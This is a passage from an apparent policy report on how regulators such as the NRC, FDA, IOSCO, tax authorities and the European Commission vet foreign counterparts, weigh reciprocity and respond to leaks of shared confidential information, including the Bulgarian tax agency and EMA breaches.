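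Regulators should therefore decide how much weight to give a counterpart's independence by considering who in its government would want the information. A government has little use for the temperature at which a drug company crystallises an ingredient, unless the state owns a competitor. But it may well want an opposition leader's bank records, and a regulator should be reluctant to send those to any authority whose head a minister can dismiss at will, however good the authority's security.

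## How nuclear authorities vet a government before sharing

For some nuclear information, the counterpart's own government may be the greatest danger. A state that wanted nuclear weapons could order its regulator to hand over foreign files, and even a regulator with honest staff and secure computers might be unable to refuse. American rules therefore involve more senior officials and require more scrutiny of the foreign government as the information becomes more sensitive.

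The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, holds four main kinds of information that a counterpart might want: ordinary safety information, companies' design data, security plans for nuclear sites, and classified information.

### Ordinary safety information

The NRC exchanges safety information with foreign regulators under written arrangements. According to NRC's *OIP-Administered International Arrangements and Letters of Agreement*, these began in May 1974 to learn from countries that ran many light-water reactors, the type that American power stations use. The NRC later signed arrangements with countries that had small nuclear programmes or were about to start one. According to NRC's *Bilateral Relations*, it now has arrangements with 50 countries and with Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community).

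Some technical information that nuclear regulators exchange needs little protection. In their *Arrangement for the Exchange of Technical Information and Cooperation* (2022), the NRC and the Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, support "the widest possible dissemination" of what they exchange, apart from confidential material. Suppose Dutch inspectors find cracks in a type of valve that American reactors also use. The NRC needs to know quickly, and the report would do no harm if it reached a third country, so vetting the NRC's ability to keep it confidential would only delay the warning.

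### Company-owned design data

Reactor designs need more protection because a competitor could profit from them. The NRC's arrangements treat them as "proprietary information", which covers trade secrets and other non-public commercial information. In September 2025 the NRC renewed its memorandum with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, partly to speed up reviews of advanced reactors, according to the NRC's *U.S., U.K. Nuclear Regulators Renew, Expand Cooperation* (2025). The two regulators will probably exchange more company designs for these reviews.

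Suppose the NRC sends ONR an American company's analysis of its reactor's cooling system. ONR and NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* sets out what should happen:

1. The NRC marks every page with a warning not to share it without the NRC's written consent, and ONR keeps the warning on every copy.
2. ONR may show the analysis to its own staff and to other British government departments without asking the NRC. It should first document that each recipient needs it for official duties, and confirm that none of them intends to use it commercially.
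3. ONR asks for written consent before showing it to contractors, consultants or companies that it licenses. These recipients must also sign a non-disclosure agreement.
4. If ONR shares the analysis in a way that breaks these terms, it promptly tells the NRC.

The nuclear memorandum allows much wider sharing within government than FDA does. The counterpart decides which departments see the analysis, and the sender has no right to see the documents that justify each decision. The same terms apply in both directions, so a British company's design could reach the US Department of Energy, which funds American reactor developers, without anyone asking ONR.

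The memorandum also covers what officials tell each other in meetings, but only if the speaker warns the listener that the information is confidential. If someone forgets to mark a document, the sender can supply a marked copy, and the recipient should try to collect the unmarked copies.

For confidential information that doesn't belong to a company, such as a regulator's unpublished findings, the sender attaches a statement that its own law protects the information and that the recipient will give it "substantially the same degree of protection". The sender doesn't have to check whether the recipient's law makes that possible.

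The Dutch arrangement has almost the same rules on marking and sharing, but the two texts differ in other ways:

| | Dutch arrangement (2022) | British memorandum (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of most duties | "Shall" | "Should", "intends to" or "is expected to" |
| Legal status | No clause denying that it is binding | States that it is not legally binding |
| Technology that could help a country make nuclear weapons | Neither side may exchange information about it | Either side may refuse to exchange information about it |
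| Length | Five years, then renews automatically | Five years |
| Notice needed to end it | 180 days | 30 days |

Under both texts, a regulator must tell the other immediately if it expects to be unable to keep its promises. This duty is broader than the British veterinary agency's promise to tell FDA about changes in law or policy, because it would also cover a budget cut that left the regulator without staff to protect the files.

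### Whether the NRC checks the counterpart

The NRC appears to rely on these clauses rather than assess the counterpart. Its May 2025 directive on how staff should conduct international work (NRC, 2025) requires the chief financial officer to review the financial terms of every international agreement before the NRC finalises it. The NRC also consults other parts of the US government or seeks their clearance. The directive doesn't assign anyone to read the counterpart's secrecy law or examine its computers. It mentions releasing non-public information to "designated countries" but doesn't explain how a country becomes one.

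The NRC does not appear to have published criteria for judging whether a counterpart can protect a company's designs. Its staff may know some counterparts well from experience, as the NRC has worked with British regulators since 1975. But a company whose design goes abroad can't tell whether anyone at the NRC considered the recipient's security. The FDA, by contrast, has to certify that a counterpart has a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets.

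The British memorandum doesn't record any ONR assessment of the NRC either. Each regulator accepts the other's promise, as the European Medicines Agency appears to have done with FDA.

The NRC examines individuals more closely than agencies. Foreign regulators sometimes lend it staff, called foreign assignees, to work in its offices. The NRC's security division reviews each assignee's background and approves a security plan that the assignee must follow. *Audit of NRC's Foreign Assignee Program* (Bell, 2016) reported that offices applied the information security requirements inconsistently because they had no specific procedure. The NRC's inspector general recommended writing one and giving assignees email accounts that would let the NRC detect sensitive information sent by mistake.

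The audit shows that an agency with written rules and a security division can still protect information unevenly in its own offices. It covered the NRC's own security, so it isn't evidence about foreign regulators, but the NRC has far less control over what happens in a counterpart's building.

### Security plans for nuclear sites

The NRC uses the term Safeguards Information for details that could help a saboteur, such as how guards protect a power station, which equipment is vital to its safety and which weaknesses its owner has not yet fixed. This information isn't classified, so Americans can see it without a security clearance. However, current federal regulations normally require an established "need to know", an FBI criminal records check and a wider background check. The NRC's presidentially appointed commissioners can authorise exceptions.

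An FBI check would often reveal little about a foreign official who has never lived in the United States. The NRC (2014) therefore adopted a separate procedure for foreign governments:

1. The foreign authority must already have signed a cooperation arrangement with the NRC.
2. When it asks for Safeguards Information, the head of the NRC's international office decides whether sharing would bring a "net advantage". The office also works with technical staff to establish whether the authority needs the information.
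3. The office asks the Commission for permission, in a memorandum that identifies the information, the recipient, the timing and the result of the net advantage decision.
4. If the Commission agrees, staff may share more Safeguards Information with that authority for five years. They must notify the Commission before each further release.
5. Before foreign visitors see the information, their government must assure the NRC that they are qualified to receive and protect it. The NRC also arranges a briefing for them on American security requirements.

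The five-year approval doesn't cover information about how a plant would withstand an aircraft crash, so staff must return to the Commission every time they want to share it. But in a life-threatening emergency, they may give Safeguards Information to people who would not otherwise qualify. An exception like this would have helped FDA in Haiti.

The directive was due to expire in June 2019, so a regulator that wants to copy the procedure should check for a later edition. It is still worth copying the step of asking the Commission, which gives the decision to people who can be held responsible for it, and the five-year limit, which forces them to reconsider.

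However, the Commission could approve a release without learning much about the recipient's security. The directive doesn't require the memorandum to describe the foreign authority's locks, computers or secrecy law. The assurance about visitors comes from their own government, and a government that wanted the information for a bad purpose would have every reason to give it. The directive requires staff to refuse access if there is any sign that a recipient can't or won't protect the information, but it doesn't require them to look for such signs abroad.

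Staff may have fuller instructions elsewhere. The directive refers to February 2011 guidelines on the net advantage decision, and the NRC's public library has an entry from the same month for the agency's *Sharing Classified and Safeguard Information* (2011).

### Nuclear technology and the countries that receive it

American companies can also share nuclear know-how abroad directly, for instance by helping a foreign firm design a reactor. The Department of Energy controls this under Part 810 of its regulations, which implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* divides destinations into two groups. The department has given general authorisation for some countries, so companies can provide many kinds of help there without separate approval. For the others, a company needs specific authorisation from the Energy Secretary.

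Sorting by destination is simple for companies, because they can look up a country before they start negotiating. But two foreign firms with identical security can face very different rules. A careful firm must wait for the Energy Secretary's decision if its country lacks general authorisation, even though a careless firm in an authorised country may not have to.

These controls also limit what regulators can exchange. The British memorandum lets either side withhold information that is subject to export controls until someone has obtained a licence. ONR could therefore have to wait for a licence even if it had always protected American files.

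For larger nuclear trade, the US government makes a formal agreement with the other government under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Act specifies what the agreement must contain, what the President must determine and send to Congress, and how Congress considers the agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Since 1978, a country without nuclear weapons has also had to accept comprehensive safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which let the agency's inspectors check that the country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

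The heads of two regulators can agree a memorandum like the one between the NRC and ONR, but a section 123 agreement is made at a higher level of government. Vice President J.D. Vance and Armenia's prime minister signed the one between their countries in February 2026, according to Nuclear News (2026).

A regulator's arrangement may rest on an agreement between governments. The *Memorandum of Cooperation* (2021) between the NRC and the Nuclear Regulation Authority of Japan opens by recognising the two governments' 1980s agreement on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The NRC could therefore start from a political judgement about Japan that others had already made, but it would learn little from that judgement about how the Japanese regulator stores its files.

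### Classified information

The NRC also holds classified documents, for example on how to prevent sabotage. The clearest public account of how it vetted foreign governments before sharing these documents is nearly fifty years old. *Transfer of Classified Non-Military Information to Foreign Governments by NRC* (Shea, 1978) proposed a procedure based on a 1958 presidential directive. Shea, the head of the NRC's international office, made the proposal after West Germany and Italy asked for such documents.

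An official first had to determine that the transfer would bring a net advantage to the national security interests of the United States. The transfer also had to meet four conditions:

- It was consistent with American foreign policy towards the recipient country.
- It was consistent with policy under the Atomic Energy Act, and with any special procedures for that type of information.
- It was consistent with American national security interests.
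- It was limited to the information that its purpose required.

None of these conditions concerns the foreign regulator's competence. A regulator with excellent security would fail if its government was hostile to the United States or if the United States had too little to gain.

The recipient government then had to promise not to pass the information to a third party without approval, to use it only for the stated purpose, to respect any patents or trade secrets, and to give it "substantially the same degree of protection" as the United States did. The NRC and ONR used the same phrase in 2025 for unclassified information. In 1978, the NRC's top manager could sign an exchange agreement only after finding that the recipient government had made appropriate provisions for protecting the information, but the 2025 memorandum doesn't require such a finding.

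Foreign officials who would receive the documents also needed clearance. Their government could vouch for them, or American officials could run their own check. The rules let American officials waive the clearance requirement for high-ranking foreigners when they thought it necessary. The waiver was probably a diplomatic courtesy, but it removed a check on the officials who could most easily break a promise to protect the documents.

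For visits by international inspectors, the NRC still combines a check on the person with an agreement between governments. Under an NRC regulation, an American nuclear company must show relevant classified material to an IAEA representative only if the NRC has confirmed in writing that the person is authorised to visit under an established agreement with the United States.

### Surveys by embassies

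American officials could use security surveys to test whether a foreign government was keeping its promises. Under the State Department's manual, which Shea attached to the proposal, ambassadors were to decide whether the host country needed a survey, considering how much classified information the United States shared with it and whether anyone had already assessed its security. The embassy could then set the depth and frequency of the surveys according to how much care the host government seemed to take.

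The manual suggested what a survey should cover:

- the relevant laws, and how the government handled violations
- clearances and security training for staff
- storage, buildings and communications
- how officials classified, distributed, tracked and disposed of documents
- security at private companies that held classified information.

This list resembles the standard that tax authorities use today, apart from the computers. It also included official and popular attitudes, which the tax standard doesn't mention. Embassy staff are well placed to judge these because they live in the country, read its newspapers and meet its officials. They might notice that ministers routinely leak to journalists, which an assessor visiting for a week could miss.

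The embassy also has a reason to be lenient. Its main job is to maintain good relations with the host government, and a survey that found serious weaknesses could damage them. Teams from Washington carried out some surveys, including some for the committee that set policy on sharing classified military information. These teams would have had less to lose from an unfavourable report.

Even with surveys available, the American government relied mainly on the recipient government's assurance to protect classified information, according to a 1976 letter from the American energy research agency that was also attached to Shea's proposal. The surveys could show that an assurance was unrealistic, but they could not make a government keep it.

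Today the NRC takes part in a different kind of visit, in which American teams go to countries that hold nuclear material from the United States to look at how they physically protect it. The NRC's 2025 directive doesn't indicate whether these teams also ask about documents. Adding such questions would take little extra work, since the guards and fences that protect the material may also protect the site's security plans.

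### Judging a whole government

The NRC is an independent regulator, but it accepts that the President leads on foreign policy, so it coordinates its international work with the State Department and other agencies. A foreign regulator that looked into the NRC's independence would have to conclude that outsiders influence its decisions about sharing.

Involving diplomats and intelligence agencies makes sense for information that could help someone build a weapon or attack a power station. They know more than the NRC's staff about whether a counterpart's government has secret military plans, though the staff can judge whether the counterpart needs a document.

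A political judgement can also go out of date. In April 2010, the NRC (2010) advised the President that a proposed section 123 agreement with Russia contained the legally required provisions and offered a "workable framework" for civilian nuclear cooperation. Russia annexed Crimea four years later and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The NRC's advice may have been reasonable at the time, but Russia would have kept any sensitive files that American agencies had already sent.

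Colombia's later break with Israel shows the same risk on a smaller scale, because a check of Colombia's foreign policy when Israel sent the Pegasus documents might have found nothing wrong.

A sender can reduce this risk by considering how long the information will stay dangerous. The NRC normally stops protecting the schedule of a spent fuel shipment two days after the fuel arrives, so a government that turned hostile a year later would gain little from an old schedule. But the layout of a power station's vital equipment may stay the same for decades, so before sending it the NRC would need confidence in future governments, which no survey can provide.

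## How regulators judge reciprocity

A regulator that is satisfied with a counterpart's law, security and government may still ask what it will get in return. Regulators call this condition reciprocity, and they use the word for at least three things:

- Equal protection: the counterpart guards the sender's secrets as well as the sender guards the counterpart's.
- Equal flow: the counterpart sends about as much information as it receives.
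- Equal ability: the counterpart's law lets it answer the sender's requests.

A country may be able to share information without being able to protect it, or the reverse. In 2018, Romania sent bank-account data to 59 partners, by the OECD's count (which includes any partners for which it had no accounts to report), so it was able to take part in the exchange. Yet Switzerland sent Romania nothing that year, on confidentiality grounds. A regulator in a country with very strict bank secrecy might protect foreign files well but be unable to answer a foreign request, because its own law prevents it from finding out who owns an account.

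Only equal protection directly affects whether a file will stay secret. Demands for equal flow or equal ability mostly concern fairness and whether the exchange is worth the effort.

### How the United States changed its law to protect foreign files

In July 2012, Congress gave some foreign files stronger protection from public-records requests, in the same amendment that let FDA send trade secrets to certified governments. Under section 708(b), in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the health secretary does not have to release information about drugs that came from a foreign government agency, even under the Freedom of Information Act, if it meets three conditions:

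1. It concerns a factory inspection, forms part of an investigation, alerts the United States that it may need to start one, or concerns a drug with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm.
2. The foreign agency provided it voluntarily, on condition that the United States would not release it to the public.
3. A written agreement between the secretary and the foreign government covers it.

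If a French inspector visits a factory in India and sends FDA a report, section 708(b) can protect the whole report. Without that section, FDA could still withhold details of the manufacturing process as trade secrets, but it might struggle to withhold the inspector's remark that the managers seemed to be lying.

The written agreement must specify how long this protection lasts. If it gives no date, the protection lasts no more than 36 months. After that, FDA can still use its other exemptions, which would protect the manufacturing details but might not cover the inspector's remark. A foreign agency should therefore check that its agreement names a late enough end date.

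FDA also can't use the section to withhold information from Congress, or information that an American court orders it to disclose. This seems fair, because FDA accepts the same limits on its partners' ability to keep information confidential.

Section 708(b) permits FDA to refuse a request for the file but doesn't forbid FDA to release it, so the foreign agency has to obtain a promise of confidentiality in the written agreement. The section also doesn't cover ordinary reviews of new medicines. If Japan's PMDA sent FDA its reviewers' doubts about whether a safe medicine worked, FDA would probably have to rely on the exemptions it had before 2012 to withhold them.

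The United States therefore offers slightly less protection than it asks for. The terms are similar for trade secrets. A certified government promises to protect American trade secrets indefinitely, and American law protects foreign companies' trade secrets without the 36-month limit. FDA's partners also promise to protect other confidential information indefinitely, but the special American protection for what they send can expire.

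### Why some countries send tax data and receive none

Tax authorities that exchange bank-account data come closer to expecting an equal flow, but some countries send data every year and get nothing back. In 2018, the Global Forum named 11 jurisdictions that did not want to receive data because they had no direct taxes, according to Knobel's *Tax justice pushes forward at OECD's Global Forum*. They included the Bahamas, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the United Arab Emirates. A government that doesn't tax income has no tax returns to compare with the data. In 2025, the Cayman Islands sent data to 84 partners.

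This arrangement makes sense for confidentiality, because sending a file to an authority that has no use for it adds risk without any benefit. But Knobel, writing for the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, called the choice "voluntary secrecy" and warned that tax evaders could exploit it. Someone could buy residency in one of these places and tell a bank that they lived there. The bank might then collect no information about the account, because no tax authority would receive it. Countries could close this gap without sending data to anyone new by making their banks collect information on all foreign residents. Knobel thought only Andorra was likely to do this properly.

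Other countries receive nothing because they fail the Global Forum's security test, and outsiders can't always tell whether a country failed or opted out. Knobel asked why Costa Rica, which was not among the 11, had chosen not to receive data. A year later, Switzerland listed it among the partners that did not meet the confidentiality requirements, so Costa Rica may not have had a choice.

Information can also flow unequally because countries adopt new rules at different speeds. From 2027, tax authorities will exchange more detailed account data, including data on some forms of electronic money. According to the OECD, 84 of 124 jurisdictions plan to start that year, and the other 40 will start one to three years later. The Global Forum said it had balanced reciprocity against the need for flexibility. Strict equality would have meant waiting for the slowest country or excluding it.

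### What the United States sends in return

The United States does not take part in that system. It exchanges tax data through bilateral agreements under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), an American law that makes foreign banks report accounts held by Americans. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the US government drafted a reciprocal version of the agreement for countries that already had a tax treaty or information exchange agreement with it, and whose governments it judged to have sufficient protections for the information. A partner with weak security could still sign the non-reciprocal version, the US Treasury's *Model Intergovernmental Agreement to Improve Tax Compliance and to Implement FATCA*.

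Even the reciprocal version doesn't produce an equal flow. The U.S. government's *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014) lists what each side must send:

| Information | Partner sends it about Americans' accounts | United States sends it about the partner's residents |
|---|---|---|
| Holder's name and account number | Yes | Yes |
| Account balance | Yes | No |
| Interest on deposits | Yes | Only for individuals who earned more than $10 in the year |
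| Dividends in investment accounts | Yes | Only from American sources |
| Proceeds from selling investments | Yes | No |
| People who control a company that holds the account | Yes | No |

Under these terms, the United States would learn the balance of an American's bank account in Madrid, but Spain would learn nothing about a million dollars that a Spanish resident kept in an American account paying no interest.

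Each tax authority has to notify the other in writing once it is satisfied that the other will keep the data confidential, use it only for tax purposes, and run the exchange reliably. The exchange normally begins when both have done so. But if the partner is satisfied and the United States needs more time to check it, the partner has to start sending data without receiving any in return. The model has no clause for the reverse case.

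Partners have accepted these terms partly because their banks can then avoid the 30% that the United States would otherwise withhold from certain American payments to them. In the reciprocal model, the United States also acknowledges the need for "equivalent levels" of exchange and commits to supporting legislation to achieve them. The two sides were supposed to discuss progress by the end of 2016. The OECD's 2025 update still describes equal exchange as a political commitment.

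The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also distinguishes between having an agreement with a country and being willing to send it data automatically. The IRS's *Updated Lists of Jurisdictions Under Deposit Interest Rules* (2022) names 94 jurisdictions that have agreements under which the United States both provides and receives information, but only 51 with which the IRS and the Treasury consider it appropriate to exchange deposit interest data automatically. The IRS will not exchange data if it has concerns about confidentiality, security or use, even when an agreement is in force. Security can't explain every absence from the shorter list, however. Japan and Switzerland were both missing, and the IRS gave no reasons for individual countries. KPMG's *Rev. Proc. 2024-42* (2024) reported that Costa Rica and Thailand joined the list in December 2024.

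The American list also shows that two careful senders can disagree about the same recipient. In 2019, the IRS cleared Cyprus and Curaçao, while Switzerland withheld data from both on confidentiality grounds. The US risked less because it would send information about interest payments but not account balances. The two countries may also have looked at different evidence, or at different months of the year.

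### How securities regulators test ability

Securities regulators care most about whether a counterpart can help them. Suppose someone in Kenya uses a broker in Uruguay to buy shares in an Australian company just before a takeover. The Australian regulator may need its Uruguayan counterpart to get the client's name from the broker. Regulators promise each other this kind of help by signing a multilateral memorandum run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). The memorandum isn't legally binding, but IOSCO screens every applicant's law before the applicant can sign.

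IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the procedure:

1. The applicant answers nine questions and attaches the laws that support its answers.
2. One of seven verification teams, whose members have experience of enforcement and of sharing information across borders, checks the answers. It may ask follow-up questions by phone or email, and it sends the applicant a draft report to comment on.
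3. A screening group drawn from existing signatories recommends a decision. If it intends to recommend refusal, it first tells the applicant which provisions it can't meet and offers it a hearing.
4. Three senior IOSCO chairs decide. The applicant can ask IOSCO's board to review the decision.

Most of the questions are about the regulator's powers, such as whether it can obtain bank records, find out who controls a company, take a statement from a witness, and help when nobody has broken its own country's law. One question is about secrecy laws that would block an answer, so strict secrecy can count against an applicant. Only two questions deal mainly with what happens to information after it arrives, one on permitted uses and one on confidentiality.

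IOSCO screens applicants by reviewing legal texts, as the EBA does, and doesn't mention any check on computers or staff. It warns applicants that its reviewers are not experts in interpreting their legislation, so the result depends heavily on how fully and honestly the applicant explains its own law. IOSCO gives applicants the reasons for a refusal. A signatory can later raise a concern that another has become less willing or able to help, and IOSCO can remove a signatory after hearing that signatory's side.

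An applicant whose law falls short can commit in writing to seek the missing powers. IOSCO then lists it separately in Appendix B, unless the applicant prefers to keep this private. Around 2010, 67 jurisdictions had qualified as signatories and another 43 had gone through the full check but still had obstacles to remove, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct*. About two in five of those screened had therefore fallen short. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight* reported that South Korea and Uruguay were among those that moved from Appendix B to full status.

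In 2013, IOSCO put more pressure on regulators that had not signed its memorandum by approving a resolution to gradually restrict their influence over its decisions. It argued that non-signatories offered potential safe havens to wrongdoers, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). Some governments also applied pressure. India, for example, let foreigners invest in its shares only if they lived in a country that had signed the memorandum or had a bilateral agreement with India's regulator, according to Markets Media's *IOSCO Tightens Cross-Border Cooperation*. A securities regulator now has to sign to qualify for full membership of IOSCO, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. The memorandum had 131 signatories by 2026, according to IOSCO's plans for that year.

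In 2017 IOSCO added an enhanced, more demanding version of its multilateral memorandum. It also lets regulators share auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, and compel people to attend interviews, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025) reports that Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined in May 2025, bringing the number of signatories to 30. By then, most regulators that could meet the original standard had still not signed up to the higher one.

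### Why Europe put time limits on its approval of American audit regulators

The EU combines several kinds of reciprocity when it decides whether American regulators may see European auditors' working papers. These papers record how an auditor checked a company's accounts and can contain the company's trade secrets. The American regulators are the PCAOB and the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB and can investigate auditors itself.

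A national authority in the EU may allow such a transfer only if the European Commission has declared the foreign regulator "adequate" and the two authorities have a reciprocal working arrangement. Transfers of personal data must meet further conditions. The Commission cited the same adequacy and reciprocity requirements in its decision considering China's audit authorities (European Commission, 2019).

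The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/1156* (2016) relies on two findings about the American regulators, the PCAOB and the SEC. Both had safeguards that prohibited and punished leaks by current and former employees, and American law allowed both to send equivalent documents to European authorities. The decision does not describe any check on the American regulators' computer systems, although American law requires a European authority to describe its own systems before the PCAOB sends it confidential findings.

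The Commission's approval has always had an end date:

| Period of approval | Reason the Commission gave for the time limit |
|---|---|
| August 2013 to July 2016 | The two sides did not rely on each other's oversight |
| August 2016 to July 2022 | The Americans wanted to evaluate European oversight further before relying on it fully |
| August 2022 to July 2028 | The two sides still did not fully rely on each other, and the EU's exemption for foreign auditors rests on reciprocity |

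None of these reasons concerns secrecy. The Commission wanted "mutual reliance", under which the PCAOB would accept a German inspection of a German audit firm instead of repeating it, and German inspectors would do the same for American firms. Regulators would then rarely need to send each other working papers. The time limits let the Commission regularly ask for progress.

Cooperation with the Americans had progressed somewhat by 2022. In 2016 the European Commission had said that EU authorities could accept joint inspections "in exceptional circumstances". Its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1297* (2022) dropped those words and reported that several countries had held joint inspections. In some cases the PCAOB had partly relied on European work, or the two sides had divided the parts of a file to inspect. A committee of European audit regulators had also reviewed the American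 legal framework for confidentiality again and found that it had not fundamentally changed.

The current approval runs until 31 July 2028. The Commission can review it earlier, and repeal it, if relevant developments make that necessary.

Whatever the motive for these expiry dates, they had the useful side effect of making the Commission check American secrecy rules in 2016 and 2022. FDA's open-ended certifications would not have required those checks. But a regulator that reads "approved until 2028" might wrongly assume that the Commission had doubts about leaks.

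### Whether to insist on reciprocity

Supporters of strict reciprocity can cite the securities regulators' memorandum, which has nearly twice as many signatories as it did around 2010. If IOSCO had let every country benefit from the memorandum regardless of that country's law, ministers would have had less reason to spend time on a bill giving their regulator access to bank records. However, IOSCO also restricted outsiders' influence, offered them help and made signing a condition of membership, so the increase doesn't show how much reciprocity achieved alone. It also shows only that more countries have the legal power to help, not that they answer requests quickly or keep the answers secret.

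This pressure seems to work less well on powerful countries. The United States has obtained account balances from its tax partners for years without sending balances back, because foreign banks needed access to American payments. The EU has sought mutual reliance with American audit regulators since at least 2013 but had obtained only part of it by 2022. It could have refused to extend its approval, but European firms that audit companies listed in the United States would then have had trouble satisfying the PCAOB. A small country that wants help from IOSCO's members has no comparable way to resist.

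Strict reciprocity can also harm patients, who have no say in it. Suppose FDA discovers that a factory has been using a toxic solvent in blood-pressure tablets that it exports to Malawi. Malawi's drug regulator may have no inspection reports that FDA wants. If FDA required an equal exchange of information, it would have to stay silent while patients took the tablets. Section 708(c) doesn't require an equal exchange, so FDA may alert a certified government that has never sent it anything. If FDA hadn't certified Malawi, it could still warn the regulator about the tablets without revealing how the factory made them.

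According to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), reciprocity rules sometimes keep low-capacity tax administrations out of exchanges of account data. A poor country may have few foreign account holders, so the data it could send is of little use to other countries. It still has to pass laws, supervise its banks' reporting and build a system to send the data before it can learn about its own residents' money abroad. Its partners could let it receive data for a few years before it has to send any, if it passes the same security test as everyone else.

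The CFTC's rule on swap data is a compromise. The CFTC considers whether a foreign regulator gives it similar access, but doesn't require it. A regulator could follow this approach by requiring equal protection and treating everything else as a reason to share more or less.

An equal exchange of information can make a regulator less careful. A regulator that receives nothing from a counterpart loses little by cutting it off after a leak. But one that depends on the counterpart's inspection reports risks losing them if the counterpart retaliates, so it may be tempted to accept a weak explanation for the leak.

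## What happens after a leak, and when sharing stops

FDA has a written procedure for dealing with a leak by a counterpart. It applies to hacking and misdirected emails as well as to deliberate disclosure. Suppose an employee of Japan's PMDA accidentally emails FDA's inspection report on an American factory to a Japanese drug company. Under the 2023 staff guide from FDA, the response would go roughly as follows:

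1. The PMDA tells FDA within one day of discovering the mistake. Counterparts must report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, and should explain how serious the leak is and what they have done about it.
2. The FDA centre that shared the report consults FDA's international policy office and decides whether to halt further sharing until a full review is complete. Any official with the power to share files can also decide to stop.
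3. FDA asks the PMDA to tell the drug company that it may not use, copy, pass on or keep the report. The company should return or destroy every copy and confirm this in writing.
4. FDA works out what kind of information leaked and asks the PMDA to notify the factory's owner.
5. FDA looks for the cause and considers asking for more safeguards, such as staff training, better computer security or changes to the commitment. It may propose ending the commitment if it doubts that the PMDA can protect information.
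6. If FDA halted sharing, the centre consults the policy office and FDA's lawyers and decides whether to resume.

The one-day limit starts when the counterpart discovers the leak, so it doesn't help if the counterpart fails to notice for months. The request to destroy copies works best on someone who received the file by accident, because a thief will ignore it.

The owner may also learn less than it needs. FDA wants the counterpart to avoid telling the owner which employee leaked the file or who received it. If the owner asks FDA for the recipient's name, staff must consult FDA's lawyers and internal investigators before answering. There are good reasons to protect an employee who made a mistake, but the owner would need the recipient's name to ask a court to stop a competitor from using its process.

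FDA follows similar steps when it leaks a counterpart's information. It must tell the counterpart within a day and then asks the counterpart to contact the affected companies. FDA may notify them itself but doesn't have to. So the foreign authority is normally expected to tell the companies, whichever side caused the leak.

The guide sets no test for when sharing can resume. FDA keeps an internal record of incidents, in which it labels each counterpart "Positive", "Previous Disclosures" or "Not Sharing". Because "Previous Disclosures" is separate from "Not Sharing", a counterpart that has leaked before can still receive files. Ending the commitment after a leak is optional, even though FDA warned in 1993 that it would stop cooperating with governments that broke their promises.

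### Bulgaria's tax agency

On 29 June 2019, a hacker broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency through an online service for refunding VAT paid abroad, according to Novinite's *Hackers have Penetrated the Bulgarian National Revenue Agency*. The attack came to light 16 days later, when someone claiming to be a Russian hacker offered the data to local journalists, according to Reuters' *Hackers steal millions of Bulgarians financial records tax agency* (2019).

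The hacker reached only about 3% of the agency's databases but exposed information on about 4 million living Bulgarians and 1.1 million dead ones, Tax Notes reported. The stolen files included tax returns and bank-account data from the international exchange system. It was the first breach of exchanged data since automatic exchange began, and the acting head of the Global Forum called it the most serious the organisation knew of.

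After the data breach at Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, Belgium immediately stopped sending data to Bulgaria, and Germany suspended exchanges of income tax and VAT data. Singapore also suspended part of its exchange, according to BNR's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures*. The Global Forum suspended every country's obligation to send data to Bulgaria and sent a team of security experts there, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019).

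Switzerland took until 20 September because its government had to formally approve the suspension (State Secretariat for International Finance, *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria*, 2019). The delay probably did little harm, since Switzerland sends this data once a year and had not yet sent that year's. A drug regulator that shares files every week would need to be able to stop much faster.

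The suspension applied only to data sent to Bulgaria. In October 2019, Switzerland was still receiving account data from Bulgaria but sending none, according to the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 75 countries on around 3.1 million financial accounts* (2019). Bulgaria had the same temporary one-way status for multinational companies' country-by-country reports that December, according to Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020).

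The Global Forum does not appear to have announced when it approved Bulgaria's repairs. In a 2022 review, the OECD found that Bulgaria's partners had no concerns about how it received data, so exchanges had presumably resumed by then. In the IRS's *Arrangement Between the Competent Authority of the United States of America*, which followed a 2024 agreement between the two governments, American and Bulgarian officials recognised that both countries had appropriate safeguards.

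Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the tax agency €2.6 million for inadequate security, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*. The agency appealed. It also built an online tool that let people check whether the hacker had taken their data, but Digital Freedom Fund's *Accountability for Bulgaria's Personal Data Leak* reported that most elderly victims did not use it. FDA's procedure depends on being able to write to the owner of a file, which is much easier with one drug company than with five million taxpayers.

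### The European Medicines Agency

In December 2020, hackers stole documents about COVID-19 medicines and vaccines from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EMA found that the hackers had breached only one computer application, and it informed the companies whose documents they had opened. Pfizer and BioNTech said the documents included some from their application for vaccine approval, according to Security Affairs' *EMA*. The hackers also stole Moderna documents, and some of the stolen files were on hacking forums by 31 December, according to NetSec.News' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*.

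The EMA does not appear to have published how long the hackers had access. No company or foreign regulator appears to have announced that it would stop sending files. The EMA reported that it and Europe's network of medicines regulators remained fully functional. The companies needed EU approval to sell their vaccines there, and a long pause in sharing could have left patients waiting for vaccines during a pandemic.

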